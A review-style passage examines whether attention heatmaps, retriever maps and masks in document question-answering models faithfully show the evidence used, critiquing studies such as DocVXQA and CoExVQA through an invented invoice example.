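Liu and colleagues infer that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it, while Zhang and colleagues conclude from much the same observation that the models find the evidence but can't make out its details. Attention alone can't settle this, because a high weight on the patch containing "1,380.00" doesn't show whether the patch's embedding encodes the right digits.

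Liu and colleagues used the selected layers to darken the rest of the page, without enlarging anything, and asked the models the same questions again. Exact-match accuracy on DocVQA rose from 73.4% to 76.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 73.4% to 77.0% for the 32B version and from 70.3% to 75.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Since the text was no larger, the gains seem to support the view that the models had underused what they could already read.

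But I'm not convinced that the gains come from the highlighting. The prompt for the darkened pages also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, which the other prompts lacked. DocVQA answers are copied from the page, so this instruction alone could raise exact-match accuracy. The sample may also be small. All 32 exact-match scores for the unmodified models are multiples of 1/128, as they would be if each came from 128 questions, which would give a standard error of about four points. The scores for the darkened pages don't fit this pattern, so the two sets of scores may not come from the same questions.

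### Right answers without the evidence

The opposite case, a correct answer that doesn't come from the relevant region, has a longer history. The clearest evidence for documents comes from Pinto and colleagues, who in 2024 erased every printed copy of the answer and still got memorised answers from Donut and Pix2Struct.

The page still mattered for these memorised answers. When Pinto and colleagues erased all the other text too, their number fell from 63 to 26 for Donut and from about 94 to 27 for Pix2Struct. A faithful heatmap would therefore often highlight the surrounding text because it triggers the memory, even though it isn't evidence for the answer. Rewording the question also reduced the number of memorised answers, and showing the page with an unrelated question never produced one.

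PaLI-3, a larger model with 5 billion parameters, behaved differently. At high resolution, it still answered some questions correctly after the answer was erased from the page, and a copy trained without those questions could also answer most of them. Some of these answers relied on general knowledge, such as the meaning of an acronym. As models improve, knowledge and inference probably become a more common source of such answers than memorised training pages.

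Outside documents, older models often answered questions without using the relevant region of the image. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, sorted answers by whether they were correct and whether they were well grounded, meaning that the model had relied on the relevant objects in the photograph. The models answered between 28% and 50% of all questions correctly but without good grounding. LXMERT answered 70.1% of the ordinary questions in one dataset correctly, but only 20.2% both correctly and with good grounding.

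The input was part of the cause. These models received a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, and Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only about a quarter of the test questions came with all the relevant information. Good grounding was impossible for many of the others. Yet their figures imply that a standard model correctly answered about 57% of the questions with incomplete information, so guessing from context must have worked well.

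They addressed this by changing the evidence. If the answer was "cat", they altered the object's description to "dog" or "bird" and asked the same question. Four ordinarily trained models answered 40–43% of the original questions correctly, but only 14–21% of the altered ones. The share of questions answered correctly without good grounding fell to 4–6%.

### Newer models with the image removed

More recent tests remove the whole image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) put 4,751 questions from ten domains, including medical images, to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image, but guessing could account for most of that figure. The share was 61% for multiple-choice questions, where five models guessing independently would reach 70%. For yes-or-no questions it was 86%, compared with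 97% from guessing.

The open-ended questions are more relevant to documents, because nobody can guess an amount such as "1,380.00" from a short list of options. At least one of the five models still answered 17.5% of them correctly without the image. A correct answer to such a question is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image, though the result doesn't mean that the models ignore an image when they have one.

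How well a model answers without the image depends heavily on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which used a benchmark designed to control for wording, models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the image lowered accuracy by up to 60 points on some 3D tasks but barely changed it on others. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

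Results from removing only part of an image are harder to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted a random 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model. On yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3%. The paper takes this as a sign that answering the benchmark's questions hardly requires vision, but the remaining quarter of the tokens may still show most objects, especially after the vision encoder has mixed information between patches. A document question that depends on one small number would be a harder test.

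### Changing the printed number

A model may attend to the "Total due" line but misread it or produce the amount some other way, so attention to that line doesn't guarantee a correct answer or prove that the answer came from there. A sufficiency test like the one by Hormazábal and colleagues doesn't fully resolve this, because a model that can answer from the visible cells may still rely on something else when it sees the whole page.

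Changing the evidence, as Reich and Schultz did with objects, would be more informative. One could replace "1,380.00" with "1,480.00" in the same typeface and repeat the question. If the answer changes to match, the model must have read the edited line, whatever its attention map looked like. This test also works on closed models, whose attention weights outsiders can't inspect, and it avoids the unnatural black or blurred areas that masking creates.

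If the answer stays at "1,380.00", the model may have memorised the invoice, read a second copy of the amount, or added the subtotal of 1,150.00 to the VAT of 230.00. Pinto and colleagues removed questions with calculable answers from their test, because a model that calculates a missing total hasn't memorised anything. Changing the VAT to 240.00 as well would help tell these explanations apart. An answer of "1,390.00" would mean that the model had added the two amounts, and that a heatmap centred on the "Total due" line had left out the numbers it used.

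## How heatmaps are drawn and what readers make of them

The colours of a heatmap depend partly on drawing choices unrelated to the model. Software stretches and smooths the scores, and researchers often remove some of the highlights before showing the map. These steps can make a map easier to read, but they can also make a weak pattern look strong or hide a fault.

### Stretching each map over the full colour range

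Suppose someone asks about the paper supplier's invoice, "What is the total amount due?", and then asks something that the invoice can't answer, "What is the patient's date of birth?" These are invented scores for the two maps, before and after rescaling to between 0 and 1:

| Patch | Total due: score | Rescaled | Date of birth: score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 | 1 |
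| Table heading | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Total due 1,380.00" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Blank margin | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The scores for the date of birth differ by at most 0.03, so that map is nearly flat before rescaling. After rescaling, the supplier's name is as red on it as the printed total is on the other map. If both maps used one scale, from 0.10 to 0.80, every patch on the date-of-birth map would come out below 0.2 and look blue.

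Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, describe the same problem in heatmaps of diseased grain. They recommend using one scale for a whole set of maps, capped at the 99th percentile of the scores, because a single extreme value would otherwise make everything else look faint. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method for mapping where a concept appears in an image, provides some evidence of the problem. Rescaling each image separately substantially raised the scores on images that didn't contain the concept.

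*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes images in which an unusually low minimum score instead makes nearly the whole picture look relevant. If a fifth patch on the date-of-birth map scored −0.20, the other four would all have normalized scores between 0.93 and 1.

At least one current tool for drawing retriever maps, documented in Sentence Transformers' *Interpretability*, still scales each map separately by default. The documentation recommends a shared range for the maps of different words in a question, so that "what" doesn't look as important as "total". It is less clear whether one scale suits different questions. ColPali's training compares pages only for the same question, so a similarity of 0.5 need not mean the same thing for two questions.

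The tool also combines a question's words by adding their similarities at each patch, unless the user chooses the maximum. With the similarities from the earlier ColPali example, the sums are 0.30 for the supplier's name, 1.20 for the table heading, 1.90 for the printed total and 1.10 for the blank margin. After rescaling, the margin's value is 0.50, compared with 0.77 when the maximum was used. According to Sentence Transformers, the sums are not a breakdown of the page score.

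### Smoothing, thresholds and boxes

*Visual Interpretability of ColPali*, a tutorial from the search database company Qdrant, includes typical drawing code that enlarges ColPali's grid of scores by linear interpolation. This turns a single high-scoring patch among low-scoring ones into a soft blob twice the patch's width and height, about 13 by 19 mm on an A4 sheet. The blob has a clear centre, although the model gave the whole patch one score. The code also places the outermost scores at the edges of the image instead of at the centres of their patches, so hot spots near the margins appear up to half a patch too far out. Drawing the patches as plain blocks would avoid both problems but make the picture uglier.

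The threshold matters a good deal for DocVXQA, which answers from a masked page. When Souibgui and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 0.8, the visible part of the page shrank from 23% to 11% on DocVQA and accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.30. On invoices, the visible part shrank from 22% to 13% and accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.33.

DocVXQA also discards highlights on patches with almost no pixel variation, which on a document are usually blank paper. In one of the paper's examples, the mask had highlighted a lot of empty background, and removing those highlights makes it look much more sensible. This is harmless in DocVXQA because the model answers from the cleaned mask, so the picture still shows what the answering pass received. Applying the same step to a post-hoc map changes the picture without affecting the model. If the model had used blank patches to store information about the page, as some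 researchers suspect ColPali does, the clean-up would remove the only visible sign of it.

The last step is to draw a box around each connected group of highlighted patches. Boxes suit lines of text, but they can also enclose many patches that weren't highlighted. For example, if a column ten patches high and a row ten patches wide share a corner patch, the group contains 19 patches, but the box around it contains 100.

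Surprisingly, at thresholds of 0.7 and above, the full post-processing both raised DocVXQA's accuracy and reduced the visible area. This is probably because the boxes restored text that the threshold had removed, while removing blank patches cut more area than the boxes added. If so, some of the model's correct answers depend on text that scored below the threshold.

Souibgui and colleagues then rank the boxes by score and keep only the best few. These are some of their results on DocVQA:

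| Boxes kept | Page visible | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.45 | 0.60 |

They chose three boxes as the best compromise between a compact explanation and a correct answer. But the number of boxes matters less because the first is so large. It covers a fifth of the page on average, which on an A4 sheet is a little less than a postcard. On our invoice, a box that size could contain the subtotal, the VAT, the total and a good part of the table. The average may also combine small boxes with a few that cover nearly the whole page, and a reader would find these very different.

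### How good the retrievers' maps are as training targets

CoExVQA, a model that predicts a heatmap, a box and an answer, is trained partly to match its heatmap to another map, called the question prior. Indrehus and colleagues compared priors from two retrievers, ColQwen2.5 and ColSmol, and from Pix2Struct's attention. For each prior, they measured how much of the answer's box fell within the top 30% of the map (recall) and how much of that top 30% fell inside the box (precision).

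They ran this check before and after a clean-up in which they dimmed every 15-by-15-pixel window with little variation, evened out the remaining noise, and set the outer 7% of the page to zero. If that means 7% on each side, the border covers 26% of the page. On an A4 sheet it would be 21 mm deep at the top and bottom, enough to darken many page numbers and letterheads. For the question "Who is the provider of this document?", the cleaned map of our invoice might be blank where the supplier's name is.

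The table gives the results on the training pages. The last column isn't in the paper; it is an estimate explained below.

| Map | Recall | Precision | Patches scoring below 0.01 | Estimated selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColQwen2.5, raw | 29.7% | 0.0062 | 0.1% | 30% (assumed) |
| ColQwen2.5, cleaned | 74.4% | 0.0119 | 57% | 39% |
| ColSmol, raw | 41.6% | 0.0089 | 0.2% | 29% |
| ColSmol, cleaned | 78.4% | 0.0128 | 59% | 38% |
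| Pix2Struct, raw | 44.7% | 0.0104 | 26% | 27% |
| Pix2Struct, cleaned | 99.9% | 0.0065 | 94% | 96% |

Indrehus and colleagues read the 99.9% as a sign that Pix2Struct's attention almost always highlights the answer. The precision suggests a duller explanation. Recall is the overlap between selection and answer divided by the answer's area, and precision is the same overlap divided by the selection's area. The size of the selection therefore follows from the two:

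$$\text{selected share of page}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{answer's share of page}}{\text{precision}}$$

If the raw ColQwen2.5 map selected 30% of the page, the answer takes up 0.0062 × 0.30 / 0.297 = 0.0063, or 0.63% of the page. The cleaned Pix2Struct map then selects 0.999 × 0.0063 / 0.0065, or about 96% of the page, so we would expect it to include the answer.

This probably happens because many patches have the same score. After the clean-up, 94% of the patches on Pix2Struct's map score close to zero. If more than 70% are exactly zero, the cut-off for the top 30% is also zero, and a rule that keeps every patch at or above the cut-off keeps the whole page.

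This calculation is approximate, because dividing one average by another doesn't give the exact average selection size. The error seems modest, since the formula gives 27% and 29% for the raw maps where it should give 30%. The 38% and 39% for the cleaned retriever maps might also be noise, or the same tie might have occurred on some of those pages. If the tie did occur, a random selection of the same size would recover nearly 40% of the answer area, and the 74.4% result would be less impressive than it appears.

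The jump from 29.7% to 74.4% raises a larger doubt because the clean-up ignores the question. If print covers 40% of a page, selecting three quarters of the printed area at random would cover 30% of the page and, because answers are printed, contain 75% of the answer area on average. That would match the cleaned ColQwen2.5 map without using the question.

The comparison therefore needs a baseline that ignores the question. The simplest one gives every patch the same score and applies the same clean-up, which leaves a map of where the print is. Only recall above this baseline's could be evidence that the maps respond to the question. Even the 41.6% recall of ColSmol's raw map could come from scoring printed areas higher whatever the question.

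The clean-up made all three maps worse on another of the paper's measures, Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is lower when a map's weight is distributed more like the answer's. ColSmol's divergence rose from 0.0791 to 0.0863. Indrehus and colleagues chose ColSmol's cleaned map because it combined high recall with a much smaller highlighted area than before, which is a reasonable basis for choosing among these three.

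### Ratings of DocVXQA's masks

For each of ten pages, Souibgui and colleagues showed 42 people the question, the correct answer and four masked versions of the page. The participants rated each version from 1 to 5 for how confident they would be answering from it alone, and for how clearly and concisely it contained everything needed to explain the model's reasoning. The visible share in the table is the average over the DocVQA test, not over these ten pages.

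| Mask | Page visible | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, threshold 0.50 | 4% | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Raw attention, threshold 0.25 | 8% | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| ColPali | 23% | 3.97 | 3.02 |
| DocVXQA | 23% | 4.49 | 3.56 |

The comparison with raw attention isn't very informative, because its masks hide far more of the page and people can hardly feel confident about text they can't see. ColPali is a better comparison, since its masks leave about as much of the page visible as DocVXQA's. DocVXQA scores half a point higher than ColPali on both scales, which suggests that people find the text DocVXQA selects more useful.

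But the participants already knew the correct answer when they judged whether they could have found it. Someone who knows that the total is "1,380.00" will recognise it at once in a masked invoice, even if the label is missing. Withholding the answer and counting how many participants got it right would have directly measured whether they could find it.

In a second study, 12 people compared DocVXQA's masks with ColPali's on 21 questions. They preferred DocVXQA's in 163 of 252 trials, or 64.7% (95% confidence interval 58.4% to 70.6%). All 12 favoured it overall, but each person chose it for only about 14 of the 21 questions on average, so ColPali's mask often looked better. If all 12 saw the same 21 questions, the interval is too narrow as a guide to new pages, because repeated judgements of one page aren't independent samples of pages.

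Souibgui and colleagues conclude that their method increases users' trust and understanding. Their participants rated and compared masks but did not have to decide whether to accept the model's answers.

### Finding answers with CoExVQA's boxes

Indrehus and colleagues came closer to testing such decisions. Their 17 participants, 11 of them students, each looked at 12 examples. In the first six, they saw the page with its heatmap and box, together with the model's answer, which was correct in four of the six. They judged 88% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones to be correct. For the correct answers, they rated the box 6.2 out of 7 and the relevance of the heatmap 4.4. For the wrong ones, the ratings fell to 2.9 and 2.3.

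For the other six examples, the researchers hid the model's answer and asked participants to find it using the heatmap and the box. Participants found the correct answer 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong. Indrehus and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are useful when the model is right and don't mislead people when it is wrong.

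Both halves of that conclusion are doubtful. The participants could also see the document, and someone who can read an invoice doesn't need a box to find the total. Without a group that saw only the plain page, we can't tell how much of the 88% was due to the explanation. The 15% is more worrying than the paper suggests. If the correct answer was legible on those pages, people shown only the plain page might have found it much more often, which would mean the misplaced box led participants away from it. Participants may also have just followed the instruction to rely on the box.

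The figures for wrong predictions come from only two examples in each part. In the second part, participants' confidence on these averaged 3.35 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 2.53. That spread is close to the largest possible for this average, so some people must have been very sure and others not sure at all. Perhaps one of the two boxes looked obviously wrong and the other plausible.

Other examples in the paper show how much this could matter. For a question about a total bill, the model drew its box around an area with no readable text and answered "$1,000.00", which most readers would reject immediately. In another case, the box was in the right place but the model read "10,596" as "10,646", an error readers can catch if they check the box a little more carefully. An error is harder to catch when the box is drawn neatly around the wrong amount, because the reader has to notice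 that the label doesn't fit the question.

The participants also compared ways of drawing the explanations. Ten preferred the coloured heatmap, saying it gave a better overview, four preferred a hard mask that hides everything below a threshold, and three had no preference. For the answer, 11 preferred a rectangle, which they liked for covering less of the page, and five preferred a mask that darkens the rest of the page. People may thus prefer the coloured heatmap, the format whose appearance depends most on how the software stretches the colours.

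### What readers can and cannot judge

Participants always saw the heatmap and the box together, so we can't tell from their ratings what they thought of each one. People may rate a heatmap higher because the box beside it is right, or lower because the box already gives the answer. Showing some people only the heatmap and others only the box would separate these effects.

Readers also can't observe whether a heatmap is faithful. Participants gave 4.8 out of 7 to a statement that the highlighted regions matched what the model relied on, but their only information about this came from the instructions. There they had been told that the model uses the heatmap to predict the box and takes the answer only from inside the box. The design enforces only the use of the box, not the use of the heatmap to predict it.

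People can judge whether a map agrees with their own reading. Their average rating for whether the heatmap was where they would look themselves was 3.7, slightly below the middle of the scale. This may not be a fault in the map. *Human Eye-Tracking for Driving Explainability in DocVQA* (Llopart Enajas, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 30 people as they answered questions about DocVQA pages, then compared them with the last-layer attention of VT5, a model that uses both OCR text and the page image. When both the people and the model answered correctly, their five most important words overlapped by only 19%.

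The model nevertheless seemed to rely on much of what people had looked at. Its accuracy stayed at 70.7% when only those regions and the answer were visible, but dropped to 46.3% when those regions were hidden and the answer was left visible. Llopart Enajas didn't hide an equal amount of other text for comparison, so part of the drop may come from losing text of any kind. Still, the result suggests that the attention map left out words the model used, and if it did, readers were right to disagree with it.

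Some results from the CoExVQA questionnaire are hard to interpret because the direction of the scoring is unclear. One negatively worded statement, that the heatmap sometimes looked plausible but highlighted irrelevant regions, averaged 5.3. Most participants agreed with this serious criticism if 5.3 is the raw score, but disagreed if Indrehus and colleagues reversed the scale. A similar statement about the box scored 5.4. Participants had just seen several wrong predictions, which makes agreement more likely.

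A similar problem affects the ratings of how misleading each heatmap format was. The hard mask averaged 6.25 and the coloured version 4.3. Seventeen whole-number ratings can't average 6.25, but four can, and four people preferred the hard mask. Those four are unlikely to have called their own favourite very misleading, so either they were rating the other format or a high score meant "not misleading".

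### Whether highlights improve decisions

The best controlled evidence about heatmaps comes from medicine, where researchers have compared an AI prediction alone with the same prediction plus a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rate heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy. But in one of its more rigorous studies, the diagnostic accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI prediction alone, and only to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Of the decisions that people changed because of the explanation, 31% became wrong.

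*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. With Grad-CAM maps, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they always read each scan without the map first, so the gains could come from the maps, from seeing the scans a second time, or from both.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated heatmaps the least effective of the explanations they tried. One complained that the map shows where the system is looking but "not whether it's confident about its predictions". The usual rescaling makes this worse because it hides how high the original scores were.

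Studies of highlighted text are closer to documents, although they don't use heatmaps. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the supporting facts in a question and in a model's reasoning cut the time people needed to check an answer by nearly 25%. The saving may not extend to incorrect answers. With *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages, average checking time fell from 73 to 67 seconds overall but stayed at 76 to 77 seconds for these. On an invoice, for example, a reader can confirm a correct total by glancing at the highlighted line but still has to search the rest of the page to reject a wrong one.

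Highlights can even discourage that search. *eTracer* (2026) had 30 people compare a model's statements with a source text. When it highlighted only the supporting sentences, people recognised supported statements well but missed many contradictions. Highlighting the contradicting sentences in red more than doubled their accuracy on contradicted statements, to 51.9%. Document heatmaps usually show relevance on one scale, with no separate colour for evidence against an answer. If our invoice had the line "Deposit received 500.00" under the total, a map centred on "1,380.00" could make a reader less likely to notice that the amount due had changed.

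The form of an explanation affects how persuasive it is. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), highlights were less effective than written explanations or bar charts at convincing people to accept a correct suggestion. But written explanations also led people without experience of AI to accept the wrong suggestion in 73.3% of cases. Similarly, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. A box around a printed amount works somewhat like a source, because the reader can check the number and its label more easily than a patch of colour.

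*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a control that would suit heatmaps well. Participants judged the size of a model's error with no written explanation, the explanation for that case, or one written for a different case. Their accuracy was 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% respectively, with no significant differences. Average confidence rose from 3.81 with no explanation to 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the mismatched one, although the increase with the mismatched explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers could run the same test on documents by showing readers the model's answer with no heatmap, its own heatmap, or the heatmap for another question about the same page, then counting how many wrong answers each group accepts.

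## Heatmaps that look trivial but are informative

Some heatmaps highlight only what any reader would have guessed. Indrehus and colleagues give an example from CoExVQA, a model that predicts a heatmap, a box and an answer. Asked which company is named at the top of the page, the model correctly answered "Johnson & Johnson and subsidiaries". Its heatmap highlighted part of the word "Johnson" and the upper part of the page. Indrehus and colleagues call this map "more trivial at first glance" but still consider the model's reasoning interpretable.

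The box rules out more than the heatmap does. CoExVQA reads its answer from a crop of the boxed area, so the decoder can't have copied the name from a signature or a footer. The heatmap rules out that text further down the page led the model to that area only if it faithfully reflects how the model placed the box. That is doubtful, since the model kept most of its accuracy when Indrehus and colleagues darkened the heatmap over the page's content.

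Even a faithful map could look the same under several explanations. The model may have followed the words "top of the page", or it may go to the header for any question about a company. It may also have recognised part of a famous name and filled in some of the rest from memory.

### When a map carries information

Even a dull-looking heatmap is informative about a model if it would have looked different had the model done something else.

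Suppose the paper supplier's name appears in the coloured header of our invoice, beside the bank details, and in the small print at the foot. If the model is equally likely to have read any of the three, our uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A map that always highlights the place the model used removes all of this uncertainty, but a map that highlights the header for every question removes none of it, even when the model did read the header.

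Most maps will fall somewhere in between. With $U$ for the place the model used and $M$ for the map, the information is

$$I(U;M)=H(U)-H(U\mid M)$$

If the map points to the right place 80% of the time and to each of the other two 10% of the time, 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain, so the map supplies 0.66 bits. A map that always colours the right place and one of the other two at random supplies log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits.

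In practice the places are rarely equally likely, which is why so many maps look trivial. Suppose the model reads the name from the band 90% of the time and from each of the other two places 5% of the time. An accurate map that highlights the band gives only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits of information, because we expected it. An accurate map that highlights the small print gives log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits. The average over many pages is 0.57 bits, and most of it comes from the few surprising maps.

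A method that always highlights the band would agree with the accurate method on 90% of these pages, so looking through sensible maps is a poor way to tell the two apart.

### Asking another question, then moving the name

A single map can't show how it would differ under other conditions, so a second map is needed for comparison, and the easiest thing to change is the question. If the map for "What is the total amount due?" highlights the band as strongly as the map for the supplier's name did, the highlight isn't specific to the supplier question. The second question should have its evidence elsewhere on the page, because two questions about the supplier could legitimately produce the same map.

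Maps also change a little when only the wording of a question changes, so this test needs a baseline. In *VisionQ* (2026), attention maps for paraphrased questions about 200 images overlapped the original maps by 76–78%. When a model judged the output of computer vision methods, its maps for different criteria overlapped by 67–71%. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the criterion moved the judge's attention little more than rewording a question would. A 70% overlap between the maps for the supplier and the total would likewise be weak evidence that the maps depend on the question.

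*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applies the same idea to the model's task. Each image contains both a digit and a shape. One model is trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlight whichever object determines the label, and they look different from the maps of an untrained model. If each image had contained only one object, both models would have had the same obvious region to use. A page with one large company name at the top also has only one obvious region.

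A heatmap can move with the question even if the model doesn't use the words on the page, because the model could have learned that names are at the top of invoices and totals at the bottom right. To test for this, one can move the name to the foot of the page and put something else in the band. Replacing the name with an invented one also helps, because the model can't have learned it in training. For the Johnson & Johnson page, one would also have to drop "at the top of the page" from the question.

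There are four possible results:

| Map after the move | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the foot | Correct | The map follows the text the model read |
| Stays at the top | Wrong | The model relies on position, and the map reveals it |
| Stays at the top | Correct | The model read the foot, and the map missed it |
| Moves to the foot | Wrong | The model misread the name, or the map doesn't reflect how it answered |

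A map that stays at the top can still be informative. If the answer is also wrong, the map has exposed a weakness in the model. Such weaknesses seem to be common in models that label the parts of a form. *Do-GOOD* (2023), which tests document models on altered documents, found that all the models had low accuracy on headers and concluded that their predictions for them depend largely on position.

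When the name is real, a separate check is needed for whether the model answered from memory. In the memorisation tests by Pinto and colleagues, paraphrasing the question suppressed memorised answers more often than altering the image did, and changing the brightness had less effect than shifting or rotating the page. If a harmless rewording makes a model lose a correct answer, the model may therefore have been relying on memory, even if the heatmap lies neatly over the printed name.

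### Question words, obvious zones and whole pages

Some heatmaps highlight only words that also occur in the question. For "What is the total amount due?", such a map might highlight "Total due" and the table heading "Amount" but not the answer, "1,380.00". The map can still show which labels the model connected with the question, which is useful when an invoice has several totals. One could test whether the connection goes beyond shared words by changing "Total due" on the page to "Balance payable". If the highlighting then moves entirely to "Amount" while the model still answers "1,380.00", the map reflects word overlap rather than what led the model to its answer.

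Pix2Struct can produce a map that looks even more trivial, with a bright patch on the question, which is drawn above the page. The patch may mean that the model used those words, but it doesn't show which parts of the document it used.

When a heatmap highlights an obvious zone, such as the header, the most direct check is to move the text, but this requires editing the page. Removing the attention that the zone receives under a neutral instruction takes less work. Zhang and colleagues divide by the neutral map, while *Thinking Without Images* (2026) subtracts it and keeps only the positive differences for its measurements.

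The two corrections can produce quite different heatmaps. In the earlier invented example, division gave a ruled line a ratio of 5 and the printed total a ratio of 4, so the line looked brighter. Subtraction leaves 0.03 on the total and only 0.0004 on the line, which seems much more sensible.

Like division, though, subtraction can dim a region the model needed, such as the supplier's name, if the model also attends to that region under the neutral instruction. Both corrections identify what changed with the question, but a region the model usually attends to can still be one it needs for the answer.

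A heatmap that covers the whole page is often a failure, but it can be accurate if the question requires the whole page. DocVXQA, a model that answers from a masked page, leaves everything visible unless its training penalises this. But to answer "no" to "Is there a signature on this page?", a model has to check every place where a signature might be. One can compare the map for this question with the map for a question whose answer is in one spot. If the second map narrows to that spot, the method can be selective, and the broad map for the signature question may be accurate. The same comparison can show whether bright patches on blank paper stay bright whatever the question.

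### Masks that show only the answer

DocVXQA's masks tended to show only the answer when ColPali's heatmaps did not guide them. Souibgui and colleagues dismiss such a mask as "a mere visual reproduction of the textual answer".

They compare this version with the finished one, whose masks show more context, on three questions. Both versions correctly answer the two questions about amounts, "450.4" and "6,000", from the full page and from the masked page. Both get the delivery point, "phipps bend", wrong. This version, whose mask looks trivial, answers "philips bank" with or without the mask, while the finished version answers "miops Reid" from the full page and "shipping pound" from the masked page. "Philips bank" gets an ANLS of 0.67 and "miops Reid" 0.55, so both look like attempts to read the right words. "Shipping pound" gets 0. Perhaps the extra visible text interfered, since a word like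 "shipping" could easily appear on a delivery form, or perhaps the mask made the right words harder to read.

This is one example from two separately trained networks, and it probably isn't typical. Over the whole test set, the version with context answered twice as many questions correctly from the masked page. Comparing the masks' faithfulness would require counting how often each version gives the same answer from both pages, including wrong answers.

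Still, a mask that looks trivial can be the more faithful one. If the answering pass only copies the number it receives, a mask that shows only "1,380.00" is a complete account of that pass. Adding "Total due" would make the mask more convincing, but it would also wrongly suggest that the pass had used the label.

Neither mask shows how the model chose that number. Jethani and colleagues use the term "control flow features" for features that determine which part of the input matters. In one of their examples, a doctor assesses a patient with chest pain. The level of troponin, a marker of heart injury in the blood, determines whether an image of the heart or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting the patient's risk of death. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image and pass on only that image, so its explanation omits the troponin level even though it matters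 for every patient.

When a selector and a predictor train together under a penalty on the amount shown, the preferred solution provably leaves out features that determine which other features to use. The proof assumes a tree of decisions in which each branch uses a different set of features. Documents resemble such a tree closely but not exactly. The label "Total due" determines which number to copy, but once the masking pass has found that number, showing the label increases the penalized area without improving the answer.

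Souibgui and colleagues attribute answer-only masks to overfitting. If they are right, more training data might help. But if Jethani and colleagues' result carries over, the training objective rewards such masks, and more data wouldn't remove them.

An answer-only mask may also contain little that the reader didn't already know. *REV* (2022) makes a similar point about written explanations. An explanation that merely restates a label can predict that label perfectly without adding any reason for it, so *REV* measures the new information an explanation provides. For a mask, the corresponding quantity is the information about the place used, given the answer:

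$$I(U;M\mid Y)$$

If "1,380.00" occurs only once on the page, a reader can find it by searching, so a mask over it adds almost no information about where the model read it. If the number occurs three times and the model was equally likely to have read any of them, an accurate mask adds 1.6 bits of information. A round answer like "6,000" may well recur in a budget, and the mask would then show whether the model took it from the equipment maintenance row or another row.

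Souibgui and colleagues' argument for including context still applies when readers want to check the answer, since they can't tell from a number alone that it is the total. A heatmap could therefore show the answer-only mask as the record of what the model read, and add the surrounding text in a different colour to help the reader.

One could test whether an answer-only mask depends on the invoice's labels by swapping "Subtotal" and "Total due" and leaving the numbers where they are. If it does, the mask should move from "1,380.00" to "1,150.00". If it stays on "1,380.00", the model may always choose the last or largest amount. The mask would highlight only an amount in both cases, but its movement would indicate that the model uses the labels, even though the mask never highlights them.

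### What a map can reveal about a wrong answer

Dull maps are often most useful when the answer is wrong, because they help to separate misreading from mislocation. Indrehus and colleagues show several such errors by CoExVQA:

| Question about | Boxed region | Model's answer | Correct answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication expenses for 1987 | The correct cell | 10,646 | 10,596 | Misreading |
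| The name in a letter | A plausible but wrong line | Virginia Slims Superslims Consumer Testi | PHILIP MORRIS U.S.A. | Mislocation |
| The total bill | No readable text | $1,000.00 | 262.05 | Mislocation, then a guess |

In the first case, the box around the right number helps a developer decide what to fix, even though it might seem to add nothing. If the model had already found the cell, training it to find table cells better wouldn't help. In the second case, the answer breaks off in the middle of a word, presumably "Testing", which suggests that the decoder copied the text up to the edge of its crop and that the mistake was in placing the box.

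A misreading can start as a slight mislocation. The model that produced "10,646" draws boxes that average only about 2.5 times the area of the target. Indrehus and colleagues suspect that a tight box can cut through a digit, so that a 7 looks like a 1. To test this, one could enlarge the box a little and run the decoder again. If it then reads "10,596", the edge of the box was the problem. But a cut doesn't always cause an error. In another example, the box cuts off the top of a signature, and the model still correctly answers "Chris".

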